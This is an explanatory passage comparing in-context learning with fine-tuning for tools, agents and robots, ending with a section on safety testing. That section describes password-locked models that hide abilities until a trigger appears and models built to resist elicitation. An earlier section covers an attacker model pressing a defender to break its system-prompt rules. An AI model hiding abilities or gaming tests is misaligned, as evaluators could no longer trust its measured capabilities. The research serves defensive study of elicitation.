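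Examples still help where a tool's description is incomplete. The description usually includes a schema, a formal list of the fields in a request and the type of value each one takes. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, describes a tool that creates support tickets. The tool's schema requires only the ticket's title and defines the due date as text. It doesn't specify whether to write the date as "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024", or when to include the customer's contact details.

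Anthropic's solution is to add sample calls to the description. One is for a critical fault and includes full contact details and a response deadline. Another, for a feature request, includes the customer's name but no contact details, and a third, for a minor internal task, has only a title. A model can use these to infer the date format, the pattern of customer numbers and the rule that urgent tickets need more information. In Anthropic's internal tests, sample calls raised accuracy on complex requests from 72% to 90%. The company doesn't report how many calls it tested or which tools it used, so the improvement may differ with other tools.

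This result differs from Hsieh and colleagues' finding that demonstrations added nothing to documentation, probably because their documentation consisted of long manuals written for people, while a schema contains little about how people normally use the tool. Examples are most useful for whatever the description leaves out, so Anthropic recommends one to five per tool, and only where the correct usage isn't obvious from the schema.

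### Demonstrations for agents

An agent may know how to make each call but not how to complete a long task. Gupta and colleagues studied this with AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent uses 457 functions in nine simulated apps to carry out everyday requests, such as sending money or managing a playlist. The agent could look up the documentation for every function, so demonstrations had to provide something the documentation didn't.

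For an agent, a demonstration is a trajectory, the full record of reasoning, actions and results from one solved task. The researchers had GPT-4o attempt 147 practice tasks, kept the solutions that passed an automatic check, and used these as demonstrations for further attempts until it had solved 141. They then tested GPT-4o on 168 new tasks. These consisted of 56 scenarios with three variants each. All the figures in the table are percentages except the number of steps:

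| Demonstrations in the context | Tasks solved | Scenarios with all variants solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 15.2 | 21.9 |
| One, written by hand, the same every time | 50.6 | 30.4 | 14.6 |
| One of the agent's own, chosen at random | 58.9 | 37.5 | 14.8 |
| One of the agent's own, from a similar task | 64.0 | 44.6 | 13.4 |
| Two of the agent's own, chosen as a pair | 65.8 | 53.6 | 11.5 |

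Most of the improvement came from having any demonstration. A randomly chosen trajectory raised the share of solved tasks by almost 24 points, and choosing one from a similar task added another five. The agent's own trajectories also worked better than the simplified one written by hand, possibly because they include the kinds of results the agent will see, though the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

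Adding a second demonstration hardly changed the number of solved tasks (64.0% versus 65.8%, a difference of three tasks), but it had a larger effect on consistency. The researchers chose two trajectories that together covered as much of the new task as possible. With this pair in its context, the agent solved all three variants in more than half of the scenarios.

Some of what the agent learned also transferred to unfamiliar tools. On 417 harder tasks with apps that appeared in none of the demonstrations, it solved 38.7% with two selected trajectories and 33.6% with the handwritten one. A trajectory can show habits that are useful in any app, such as checking a function's documentation before calling it.

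The main drawback is that the scaffold sends the demonstrations to the model again at every step, so each extra trajectory adds around 100,000 tokens over a task. As an alternative, Gupta and colleagues tried snippets. After each step, software compared the agent's latest reasoning with the reasoning in the stored trajectories and added one or two short matching passages to the end of the context, for the next step only. This used very few extra tokens and generally helped, but when the agent already had two well-chosen trajectories, adding snippets did not change its score of 65.8%.

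These results come from a single benchmark and one model, GPT-4o, from 2024. Newer models have had much more training as agents and probably need less help with basic procedure, but the context still has to show them how a particular organisation does things.

### Too many tools, or tools that look alike

A model can in principle use any number of tools, but their descriptions take up space in its context window. In an example from Anthropic, an agent connected to five common workplace services has 58 tools, whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. The 11 tools for the messaging service Slack account for 21,000 of these. Inside Anthropic, tool descriptions had reached 134,000 tokens before engineers reduced them. Context windows of a million tokens make the descriptions easier to fit, but users still pay for every token and the model still has to find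 the right tool.

According to Anthropic, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong parameters, which are the values a request passes to a tool. These mistakes are more likely when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. If a model picks the second when it should have picked the first, it will send a private message to a whole group, and the scaffold will run the request because it is valid.

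One remedy is to keep most descriptions out of the context until the model needs them. The model starts with a search tool, whose description takes about 500 tokens, and uses it to find three to five tools relevant to the task. In Anthropic's example, this reduced the initial context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. It also improved accuracy on tests with many tools, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The newer model already coped much better with all the descriptions at once, so the benefit may be smaller still for the models of late 2026.

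If a model finds its tools by searching, it can't use a tool that the search misses. The search compares the model's query with each tool's name and description, so a tool called `query_db_orders` with the description "Execute order query" is harder to find than one whose description mentions customers, dates and shipping.

The results of tool calls also take up space in the context. To find out which of 20 employees overspent on travel, an agent that makes one call at a time might bring more than 2,000 expense items into its context and then have to add them up. Anthropic instead lets the model write a short program that makes the calls, adds up the expenses and returns only the names of the people who went over budget. On complex research tasks, this reduced average token use from 43,588 to 27,297. It improved accuracy only slightly, for example from 25.6% to 28.5% on a test of finding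 information in internal documents.

Models still struggle with unfamiliar tools when the documentation is poor. In Hsieh and colleagues' command test, performance rose as the prompt included more of each manual, up to about 600 words, and then fell. They attribute the fall to the models' trouble with long texts, which should matter less for newer models. Missing information is harder to overcome. *PLAY2PROMPT* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that tries a tool with various inputs and uses the results to correct the documentation and write examples. This improved the performance of both open and proprietary models on real tools without changing their weights. But trial and error is safe only if mistaken calls do no harm, which is true of a weather service but not of a payment system.

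### Moving a robot with a tool

A model can also use tools to control a robot arm. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to simulated and real robots through five tools. One shows the model camera images. Another moves the arm by a distance and angle that the model writes as numbers, then returns new images. The other three supply a demonstration, check whether the task is complete and end the session. GPT-6 Astra had no extra training for these robots and no help from a separate robot model.

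The researchers tested which kinds of demonstration helped on five difficult simulated tasks, with ten attempts at each. The demonstrations showed the same task in a different scene, so the model couldn't simply replay the movements.

| Demonstration in the context | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| First and last video frames | 46% |
| Frames from the whole video | 64% |
| Written description of the steps | 78% |
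| Video frames and a record of the arm's movements | 82% |
| Video frames, movements and written steps | 86% |

Video frames alone did not help, and the first and last frames seem to have made the results worse. In one task, where the model had to take a bowl out of a cabinet drawer, the frames helped it identify the right bowl, but it tried to reach in from a direction that the cabinet blocked. With written steps, it found a workable approach. In another task, the microwave door got in the way each time the model tried to grasp a mug from above. With the recorded movements in its context, it turned the arm and succeeded.

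With 50 attempts per row, the rise from 64% to 86% is unlikely to be chance, but the four-point difference between the last two rows is only two attempts. The form of the information also mattered for touch. On a different set of tasks, the model succeeded in 30% of attempts when it received touch sensor readings as images, and in 50% when it received the same forces as numbers in text.

Giving a model a tool that moves a robot arm doesn't give it a good sense of how arms move. Without demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 11.1% of attempts on a new benchmark of simulated tasks that require precise alignment and rotation, and in 40% on real robots. It was also slow, because it had to process a long context before each movement. *RoboICL* (2026) reports better results with the same model when the context includes both demonstrations and a record of what has happened so far. With this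 context, the model scored higher overall on 30 simulated tasks than the specialised robot systems it was compared with.

### Robots that learn from one demonstration

Other companies have built models specifically for robots. These models output movements directly, so their set of actions is fixed, as in classical reinforcement learning. Their context can still change which task they carry out.

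Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a robot model whose context window holds 30 seconds of video and other sensor data. The researchers placed one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in the window, such as a person unzipping a pencil pouch with hand-held grippers. The robot attempted the same task with no change to the model's weights and succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks. When the window held two demonstrations, one of opening a pouch and one of taking money out of it, the robot did one after the other and made connecting movements that neither demonstration contained. Generalist AI acknowledges that the tasks were simple and short, and that skills learned this way are more brittle than those from fine-tuning.

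Later that month, Skild AI's *Introducing S1* reported results on tasks of up to ten minutes, including potting a plant and cooking a pancake. The company trained two versions of its model on the same 100,000 hours of data. One version received each task as a video demonstration and the other as a written instruction. On tasks that were not in the training data, the version given videos succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 9% for the version given written instructions.

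The 66% is the success rate for individual steps, not whole tasks. When the robot failed at a step, a person fixed the problem so that the test could continue. If a task had ten steps and the robot had a 66% chance at each, independently of the others, it would complete the whole task without help less than 2% of the time. Skild AI doesn't report the real figure, which could be higher because the robot sometimes noticed a mistake and tried again. DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1* points out that the company has not released the benchmark or a technical report, and gives no number of trials, margins of error or comparison with anyone else's model.

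It is also uncertain how new the tasks were. Skild AI argues that its rivals mostly tested short tasks or ones already covered by their training data. Its best evidence that one of its own tasks was new is the pancake flip. Deepak Pathak, its chief executive, told The Robot Report that his team searched all of its training data for flipping of any kind and found none. Outsiders can't repeat that search. Even if it missed nothing, the model may have combined movements it had learned separately, such as sliding a tool under an object and turning the wrist.

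The companies' accounts also differ on where the ability comes from. Generalist AI reports that it emerged from ordinary pretraining, without any training aimed at learning from demonstrations. Skild AI deliberately trained its model to learn from demonstrations by specifying every training task through one. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, finds this year's results very promising but thinks the ability doesn't seem to arise naturally in robot models as it did in language models, and that developers often have to train for it. GEN-1.5 may be an exception, but outside researchers would need access to the model and its training data to check.

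Learning from one demonstration has a limit that more training can't fully remove. The same movements can fit different goals, as Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *ICLR*. If a person picks up a red cup and puts it on the left-hand shelf, the robot can't tell whether the colour matters, the shelf matters, or the person only wanted to clear the table. Similarly, the single line "sparrow -> zem" left the meaning of "zem" open. Nguyen and colleagues address this by including explicit information about the demonstrator's intention in the prompt.

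## When is it better to adapt through the context and when through the weights?

The context is usually the better place for information that is new, specific to one setting or likely to change, because the model can use it immediately and a person can remove it later. Changing the weights makes more sense for a stable behaviour that a model needs in a very large number of calls, or for one that examples fail to convey. Agents can also do both, which worked best in a comparison from November 2026, although most of the improvement came from the context.

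### What each route costs

| | Through the context | Through the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Works from the next call | Needs a training run first |
| Cost | Extra tokens in every call | Training, then storing and running the new weights |
| Capacity | Whatever fits in the context window | Far more examples, but new ones can overwrite old ones |
| Persistence | Lasts as long as the text stays in the context | Lasts until someone replaces the weights |
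| Side effects | Disappear with the text | Can damage unrelated abilities |

Suppose a prompt contains 20 demonstrations of 300 tokens each. They add 6,000 tokens to every call, or 600 million tokens over 100,000 calls. At an assumed price of $2 per million input tokens, that costs $1,200.

Caching can reduce this cost. In most language models, the keys and values that attention uses at each position depend only on the text up to that position. If every prompt starts with the same demonstrations, the provider can compute their keys and values once and reuse them in later calls. If a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, the 600 million tokens cost about $120, plus a little for refilling the cache when it expires. But changing a word in the prompt makes the stored results useless for everything after it, so the demonstrations have to come before the question and stay in the same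 order. Picking different demonstrations for each question loses most of the saving. Cached tokens still take up space in the context window.

Fine-tuning avoids the extra tokens but usually needs more examples. Zhao and colleagues needed at least 2,000 to match Llama 3.1 8B's performance with a few in its context. Three passes through 2,000 examples of 300 tokens come to 1.8 million tokens. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so this equals reading 5.4 million tokens, or the 20 demonstrations in 900 calls. If cached tokens are charged at a tenth of the usual price, it equals 9,000 calls. Fine-tuning would therefore take less computation for 100,000 calls, but it also requires collecting 2,000 good examples and testing the new model. A company may have to repeat this work whenever it switches to a newer base model.

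Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the space needed to store separate weights. It freezes each matrix of weights W and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million entries. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows (a rank of 8), together they have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many. One copy of the base model can then serve many customers, with a separate set of these small matrices, called an adapter, for each.

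Weight updates can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *TSRL* (2026) cites earlier findings that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on expert examples, for about the same performance on the new task.

Adapting through the context leaves the weights intact, but repeatedly rewriting a prompt can still lose earlier gains. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, had Qwen3-8B learn to use tools, then answer financial questions, then answer biology questions. One method, GEPA, repeatedly revises the system prompt and keeps the revisions that score best. It improved the financial answers by almost 40%, but almost all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. Fine-tuning with a form of self-distillation, which kept the model close to its own earlier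 predictions, was the only method that ended with all three scores at or above their starting points.

A developer can undo this kind of forgetting by saving the financial prompt and using it again for financial questions. This only works if the software can identify each question's subject.

### New facts and what follows from them

A model fine-tuned on the sentence "B's mother is A" often can't answer the question "Who is A's son?" Training on that sentence makes A more probable after "B's mother is", but does not directly make B more probable after a question about A. Models can readily answer the question if the sentence is in the context instead.

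Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its context or through fine-tuning. One test used 3,600 sentences about invented celebrities, such as the director of a film that does not exist. The sentences about the tested celebrities always gave the name before the description. The model then had to match a description to the right name out of four. It was almost always right when the sentences were in its context, but after fine-tuning on them it did worse than guessing and was almost always wrong. The fine-tuned model tended to pick the names of other celebrities, which had sometimes come after the description in training.

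A richer test described 110 categories of animals and objects in invented words. For example, from "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony", the model should conclude that gruds are rony. Putting the facts in the context again worked better than fine-tuning for reversed facts and for conclusions that combine two facts, but the difference was smaller. The fine-tuned model got some of the reversals right, perhaps because it could also reach the answer from related facts in the training data. When the only fact given about a category was which larger category it belonged to, using the context hardly helped.

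The researchers then combined the two approaches. They put the training data in a model's context, had the model write down what followed from it, including rephrased and reversed statements, and added these statements to the fine-tuning data. The model fine-tuned on this expanded data often did better than the model with the original data in its context. Ordinary fine-tuning had not taught the model these conclusions, even though the original data implied them.

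These experiments used one model from 2024 and mostly nonsense words. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the context, because the model did worse when there were too many. The advantage of using the context may therefore shrink as the material grows.

Fine-tuning can work better than in-context learning when new cases are of the same kind as the examples. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught artificial languages to 18 open models with up to 13 billion weights. Each language consisted of strings generated by a hidden grammar, in which one symbol might become "3 1" or "1 2 3". After giving a model up to 1,024 example strings, they checked whether it assigned higher probability to valid new strings than to invalid ones, some of which differed by only a few tokens. Fine-tuning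 generally did better when the test strings came from the language the model had learned. When they came from a different language, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only if the languages were similar.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons of in-context learning and fine-tuning disagreed partly because they were unfair. Some gave the two methods different numbers of examples or used different models, and others stopped fine-tuning after a single pass through the data. The results also depend on the test. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning generalised better to unfamiliar data than in-context learning did.

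### Agents that learn from their own attempts

An agent that works in the same place every day can learn from experience how its tools behave and where things are. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, tested whether this experience is more useful in the context or in the weights. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, 109 tasks in four environments:

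- 22 software faults in xarray, a code library for working with data
- 21 tasks in AppWorld's simulated apps, mainly involving files
- 22 experiments in a text-based laboratory, such as measuring a melting point
- 44 faulty queries to repair for one financial database

The agent worked through the tasks in each environment in five different random orders. It made 16 separate attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score. It then learned from those attempts and made at least one more round of attempts at the same task to gain experience before moving on. The scores therefore measure whether earlier tasks helped with later ones. The agent learned only from its own attempts and feedback such as how many tests had passed, without outside demonstrations.

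To adapt through the context, the software placed full records of past attempts before the new task, up to about 76,000 tokens. The researchers tested four policies for managing this space, combining two choices. The software kept either the best attempt from every round, even if it had failed, or at most one successful attempt per task. When the space ran out, it either dropped the oldest records or stopped adding new ones. On average, keeping only successes and stopping when the space was full worked best.

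To adapt through the weights, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter with either GRPO or self-distillation. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same round. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and success earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.25. Training makes each successful attempt more probable, with a strength of 0.75, and each failure less probable, with a strength of 0.25. If all 16 fail with a reward of zero, the model learns nothing from them. In self-distillation, a copy of the model is given extra information, such as a successful attempt at the same task, and the model learns to match the copy's predictions without that information.

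The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, using the best context policy on average:

| Environment | No adaptation | Self-distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Context only | Context and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code library | 13.4 | 16.8 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Apps | 57.7 | 44.8 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Laboratory | 15.6 | 19.2 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
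| Database | 28.5 | 27.8 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 27.1 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Putting past attempts in the context raised the average by more than 20 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by about eight. Even the worst context policy reached 43.5%. The evidence is strong for this model and these tasks, because both policies that kept only successful attempts beat the unadapted agent in all 20 combinations of environment and task order.

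The evidence that combining both routes beats the best context policy is weaker. The difference is 2.2 points, the researchers picked the best versions after seeing the results, and success in the app environment fell. Reinforcement learning helped most with the worst context policy, which stored failures as well as successes and stopped adding records when the space was full. It raised that policy's average by 6.3 points and helped in all 20 combinations. With the other three policies, it added only 1.1 to 2.4 points.

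### Why agents with experience skipped checks

Agents with past attempts in their context wasted less effort. In the app environment, they soon looked up almost no documentation, since those attempts showed which functions to call. They also finished more tasks within the step limit. But they often skipped steps that the current task needed, such as inspecting the data or checking that a solution worked.

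One task was to split a $119 electricity bill with three roommates and request their shares. In the attempt that Mirtaheri and colleagues show, the agent with only past attempts in its context requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted without checking. The agent that was also trained with reinforcement learning calculated $119 ÷ 4 = $29.75, verified the three requests and then submitted. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 of 16 for the other agent.

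A likely explanation is that the records mix two kinds of knowledge. A payment function works the same way from task to task, so the agent can safely skip looking it up again. But the agent can't tell from old records whether it has requested the right amount this time, so it still needs to check. An agent that imitates a short, successful attempt may skip both the lookup and the check.

This would also help explain the database results, where adapting through the context worked no better than reinforcement learning. Repairing a query often depends on the particular data, but agents with past attempts in their context increasingly submitted a repair without running any queries first. They succeeded slightly more often than unadapted agents, but also submitted more wrong answers. The two policies that kept failed attempts brought no improvement. The database environment also had twice as many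 tasks as any other, which gave training more time to have an effect. When the software kept failures and dropped the oldest records, the context held attempts from only about 19 of the 43 earlier tasks by the end.

Adding reinforcement learning restored many of the checks but not the unnecessary lookups. This may be because attempts with a check succeed more often, so training makes checking more likely. Self-distillation did not reliably have this effect, perhaps because the copy of the model that provides the target predictions already has a solution or feedback, so exploring helps it less.

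The study does not prove that missing checks caused the failures. On the last database task in one run, the unadapted agent always ran a query first and the agent with past attempts never did, but both failed all 16 times. The grader required the rows in an order that the task had not specified. Forcing some agents to check and preventing others from checking would be a better test.

Experience from one environment can also make an agent worse in another. When the researchers moved stored records between environments, the agent did better with the code library but worse in the apps, whichever of the other three environments the records came from. Those tests used agents from only one task order.

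### When changing the weights worked better

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, found the opposite in a contest between two models. Qwen3-8B had to follow several rules in its system prompt, such as format requirements and bans on certain content. Another model played a user who had up to three attempts to make it break a rule, adapting to its replies. The contest used 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and each scenario had its own rules.

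Without adaptation, the defending model followed all its rules 27.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% when its context included feedback on earlier attacks. Three ways of training a LoRA adapter raised the rate to 43.9%, 49.0% and, with self-distillation, 75.2%. Some of these scenarios had appeared in training, so performance on later, unseen groups is a fairer measure. On those groups, the model averaged 28.3% with feedback in its context and 61.2% with self-distillation.

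The contest differs from Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment in several ways:

- The agents in the app environment could reuse facts, such as which function sends a payment request. The defender mainly needed a general habit of putting the system prompt first, because each scenario combined different rules.
- The defender's context held the earlier attacks, whether it had resisted them, and comments on the result, but not its own replies. It therefore contained many examples of attacks and none of a good defence. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents could see complete successful attempts.
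- The defender had a limit of 20,000 tokens for its prompt, compared with about 76,000 for stored attempts alone in the other study.
- The attacker needed to find only one weakness, while the defender had to obey every rule.

This is a poor test of few-shot learning because the defender's context lacked good replies. In the self-distillation method, the copy of the model saw successful replies as examples. Repeating the experiment with those replies in the defender's context would show how much of the gap comes from the weights and how much from better information.

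Self-distillation also gave opposite results in the two studies, so the effect of changing the weights depends heavily on the procedure. Fallah and colleagues reused each stored example for up to 50 updates, and self-distillation reached 75.2%. With a limit of one update per example, it reached 45.3%.

### One direction or many

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, compared what the two routes do inside a model. For an input x, let h(x) be the vector at the last token of the input after some layer. The change due to adaptation is

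F(x) = h_adapted(x) − h_base(x)

The researchers split this change into its average over all inputs, which they call the shared component, and a remainder that varies by input. For example, suppose adaptation moves one input by (3, 1) and another by (3, −1). The shared component is (3, 0). Its squared length is 9, and each full change has a squared length of 10, so the shared component accounts for 90% of the change.

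In a study of 18 models with up to 27 billion weights, LoRA adapters were trained on 17 standard tasks. On average, 83% of the change they made was the same for every input. Adding only this shared part of each adapter's output kept 85% of the improvement in accuracy. Fine-tuning therefore seems to push all inputs in much the same direction, while the model distinguishes between them mostly with its existing weights. Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, produced nearly the same pattern.

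Demonstrations worked differently. The researchers put four in the context and compared the result with a LoRA adapter trained on 160 answers. They tested three types of behaviour. Traits included answering in French or like a pirate. Transformations applied a simple rule, such as repeating the last word of the input. Arbitrary mappings were a letter cipher and a table of words, which the model could not have known beforehand. The gains are on a scale from 0 to 1:

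| Behaviour | Gain from demonstrations | Gain from LoRA | Demonstrations' gain kept by the shared component | LoRA's gain kept by the shared component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | 0.30 | 0.57 | 64% | 87% |
| Transformations | 0.60 | 0.94 | 46% | 89% |
| Arbitrary mappings | 0.02 | 0.87 | too little gain to measure | 70% |

The shared component preserved less of the effect of demonstrations, so more of that effect depends on the particular input. Xiong and colleagues found similar evidence in their work on reversing sequences. Still, removing the shared component eliminated all the benefit of demonstrations on traits and transformations. Its direction was almost unrelated to that of LoRA's shared component, but the total changes produced by the two methods became more alike in later layers. The methods may therefore reach similar behaviour from different starting points.

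On arbitrary mappings, the models did not use the 26-word table even though the prompt included all of it, along with the four examples. These models learned an arbitrary table much better through training. That may not hold for stronger models, since Jerry Wei and colleagues found that larger models were better at learning arbitrary labels from context.

The comparison favours LoRA in other ways too. The adapter was trained on 160 answers, while the prompt contained only four demonstrations. The researchers also scored two of the four traits by how closely the wording matched reference answers, which the adapter had been trained to imitate. In nine of the ten instruction-tuned models whose pirate answers they read, between 36% and 99% of the answers written with demonstrations contained pirate language, even though the average gain on that trait was only 0.11. The trait scores therefore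 understate how often demonstrations worked. They also measure only how well a model adopts a manner, not how firmly it keeps a persona when a user challenges it.

### Notes and playbooks

A scaffold can store notes and put them back into the context, which is a middle route between a temporary context and new weights. This agent memory can hold complete records of past attempts, short reflections on what went wrong, or a playbook of strategies. Coding tools such as Cursor, Cline and Aider use rule files, which developers revise as a project changes. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats these files as a way for an agent to keep learning without changes to its weights.

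*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) does not count frozen weights with a temporary context as continual learning, but accepts that outside memory can carry information between attempts. The practical test is whether notes kept in that memory improve later attempts.

An early test of this used Alchemy, a game in which players dip stones in potions to make them more valuable. Hidden rules determine what each potion does and stay the same for ten rounds, so a player who experiments early should score higher later. Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, found that models did not reliably improve from round to round, even with the full history in their context. A later version tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o4-mini, and none improved significantly without help.

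That didn't always mean a model had learned nothing. Gemini learned enough within the first trial to do well from the start. Gemini and o4-mini also beat a strategy of trying potions at random, which conventional reinforcement-learning agents had failed to do after a billion training games. Each condition had only ten games, so the study could have missed small improvements.

When asked to write a summary after each trial, all the models except o4-mini improved significantly. The summaries added no information to the history, so the models must have had trouble using the raw history. Explaining the game's general principles in advance raised average scores even more.

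The researchers then changed the hidden rules halfway through a longer game without telling the models. Gemini and Claude recovered fully when they had summaries and some background information, but without either, their scores collapsed and stayed low. Old notes can become misleading when the rules change, so an agent has to notice when they no longer apply.

Later work has shown that summaries aren't always necessary. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents improved a great deal with raw records of past attempts, although those records came with clear feedback on success, and the results were best when failed attempts were left out. Harrington and colleagues tested ACE, which maintains a playbook by adding, keeping or deleting individual entries. On chains of tasks in which each action changed the starting point for the next, both the playbook and supervised fine-tuning beat the unadapted model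 at every length, but success still fell as the chains grew longer.

Notes have a practical advantage over weights because people can read them. If an agent has written down the wrong refund limit, an employee can find the line and correct it. If the model learned the same mistake through fine-tuning, it is spread across many weights. Notes can also be moved easily to a new model, while an adapter only works with the model it was trained for.

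### Moving behaviour from the context into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a certain context as it previously did with it. In the notation used earlier, c is the context to remove, x is a question and w are the original weights. Training looks for new weights w′ that make

P(y | x; w′) as close as possible to P(y | c, x; w)

across many questions. The procedure has three steps:

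1. Run the original model with the demonstrations or instructions in its context, and record its answers or the probabilities it gives to each token.
2. Remove the demonstrations or instructions, but keep the questions.
3. Train the model to produce the same answers or probabilities from the questions alone.

With the zem and pol demonstrations in its context, a model might give "pol" a probability of 0.9 for the penguin. After successful distillation, it would give about the same probability without the demonstrations. Removing the 6,000 tokens of demonstrations in the cost example would save 600 million tokens over 100,000 calls. But everyone who uses the new weights would get the same labels, and a customer with a different labelling system would have to override them.

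Lampinen and colleagues' method of training on written-out conclusions is closely related, because it also stores the results of in-context reasoning in the weights. Self-distillation is closely related too. Harrington and colleagues adapted its supervised version, in which the model originally learns from the predictions it makes with a demonstration in its context.

Distillation can only pass on what the model does with the context, including its mistakes. If past attempts lead an agent to skip checks, training it to imitate that behaviour could make the habit permanent. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments in the app environment, self-distillation alone lowered the agent's success rate from 57.7% to 44.8%. It is therefore safer to test a behaviour in the context first, where mistakes are easy to reverse, and to distil it only when it works reliably and has stopped changing.

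## What does this mean for testing and controlling a deployed model?

A safety test shows how a model behaves in the contexts the testers tried, and the same weights may behave differently in others. The most informative tests therefore use the prompts, tools and long sessions the model will have when deployed. Post-training makes models less sensitive to bad contexts, but in 2026 several models that had been through their developer's safety tests acted badly in a situation those tests had left out.

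### Why one test of the weights is not enough

A model has some probability of producing harmful output in each context. A test estimates the average of these probabilities over the contexts the testers chose. The rate of harmful output in deployment is the average over the contexts that users, documents and tools supply, so it can be very different from the test estimate even though the weights are the same.

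Suppose a model does harm in 0.01% of ordinary conversations and in 40% of conversations of one unusual kind, which makes up one conversation in 1,000. Testers who use only ordinary conversations would estimate a harm rate of 0.01%, or about 1,000 harmful conversations in ten million. In deployment, ten million conversations would include about 5,000 harmful ones, 4,000 of them of the unusual kind. Running more of the same tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about five times too low.

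Testers can't easily guess which unusual contexts will change a model's behaviour. A trait can appear suddenly once the context contains enough examples, bad answers in one field can lead to bad answers in others, and a persona can fade over a hundred rounds of conversation.

Tests are still useful, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in 1,000 varied contexts will probably refuse it in a similar one. The disagreement is over which differences between contexts matter and how well post-training can keep behaviour steady across them.

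### One model, two set-ups

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games, suggest how much a model's set-up can matter. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal themselves. The score measures a model's efficiency relative to that of people. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, according to *Results* by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. It scored 70.3% in the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

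More detailed figures exist for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, in per cent, for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
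|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 points in the standard set-up and by about three in the adapted one. Someone testing whether more reasoning helps this model would therefore reach quite different conclusions depending on the set-up.

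OpenAI had already investigated the cause using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize also found a large effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

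These differences measure the effect of the whole scaffold, not of the demonstrations alone. The weights also matter a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%, compared with 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in the standard set-up.

ARC Prize now reports results from both set-ups because the standard one compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the context management its developer designed for it. The adapted result usually matters more for a safety test, because a weak scaffold can make a model look less capable than the product people will use.

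### Bringing out a model's full ability

Elicitation in testing is the attempt to bring out everything a model can do. When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the context may not have brought it out. A tester who wants to rule out a dangerous ability has to tell which is the case.

Researchers can study the problem by hiding an ability on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt and Roger, 2024) describes models fine-tuned to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. This is an extreme case of context-dependent behaviour, since the same weights perform well with the password and poorly without it. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the abilities without the password, and it sometimes unlocked other abilities, even ones behind a different password. Because the demonstrations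 were used as training data, the result doesn't show that the same few would work in a prompt.

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared the two routes in *The Elicitation Game*. They hid abilities in a similar way and built some models to resist recovery. Prompting methods such as few-shot examples could recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the more resistant models. They recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access it requires.

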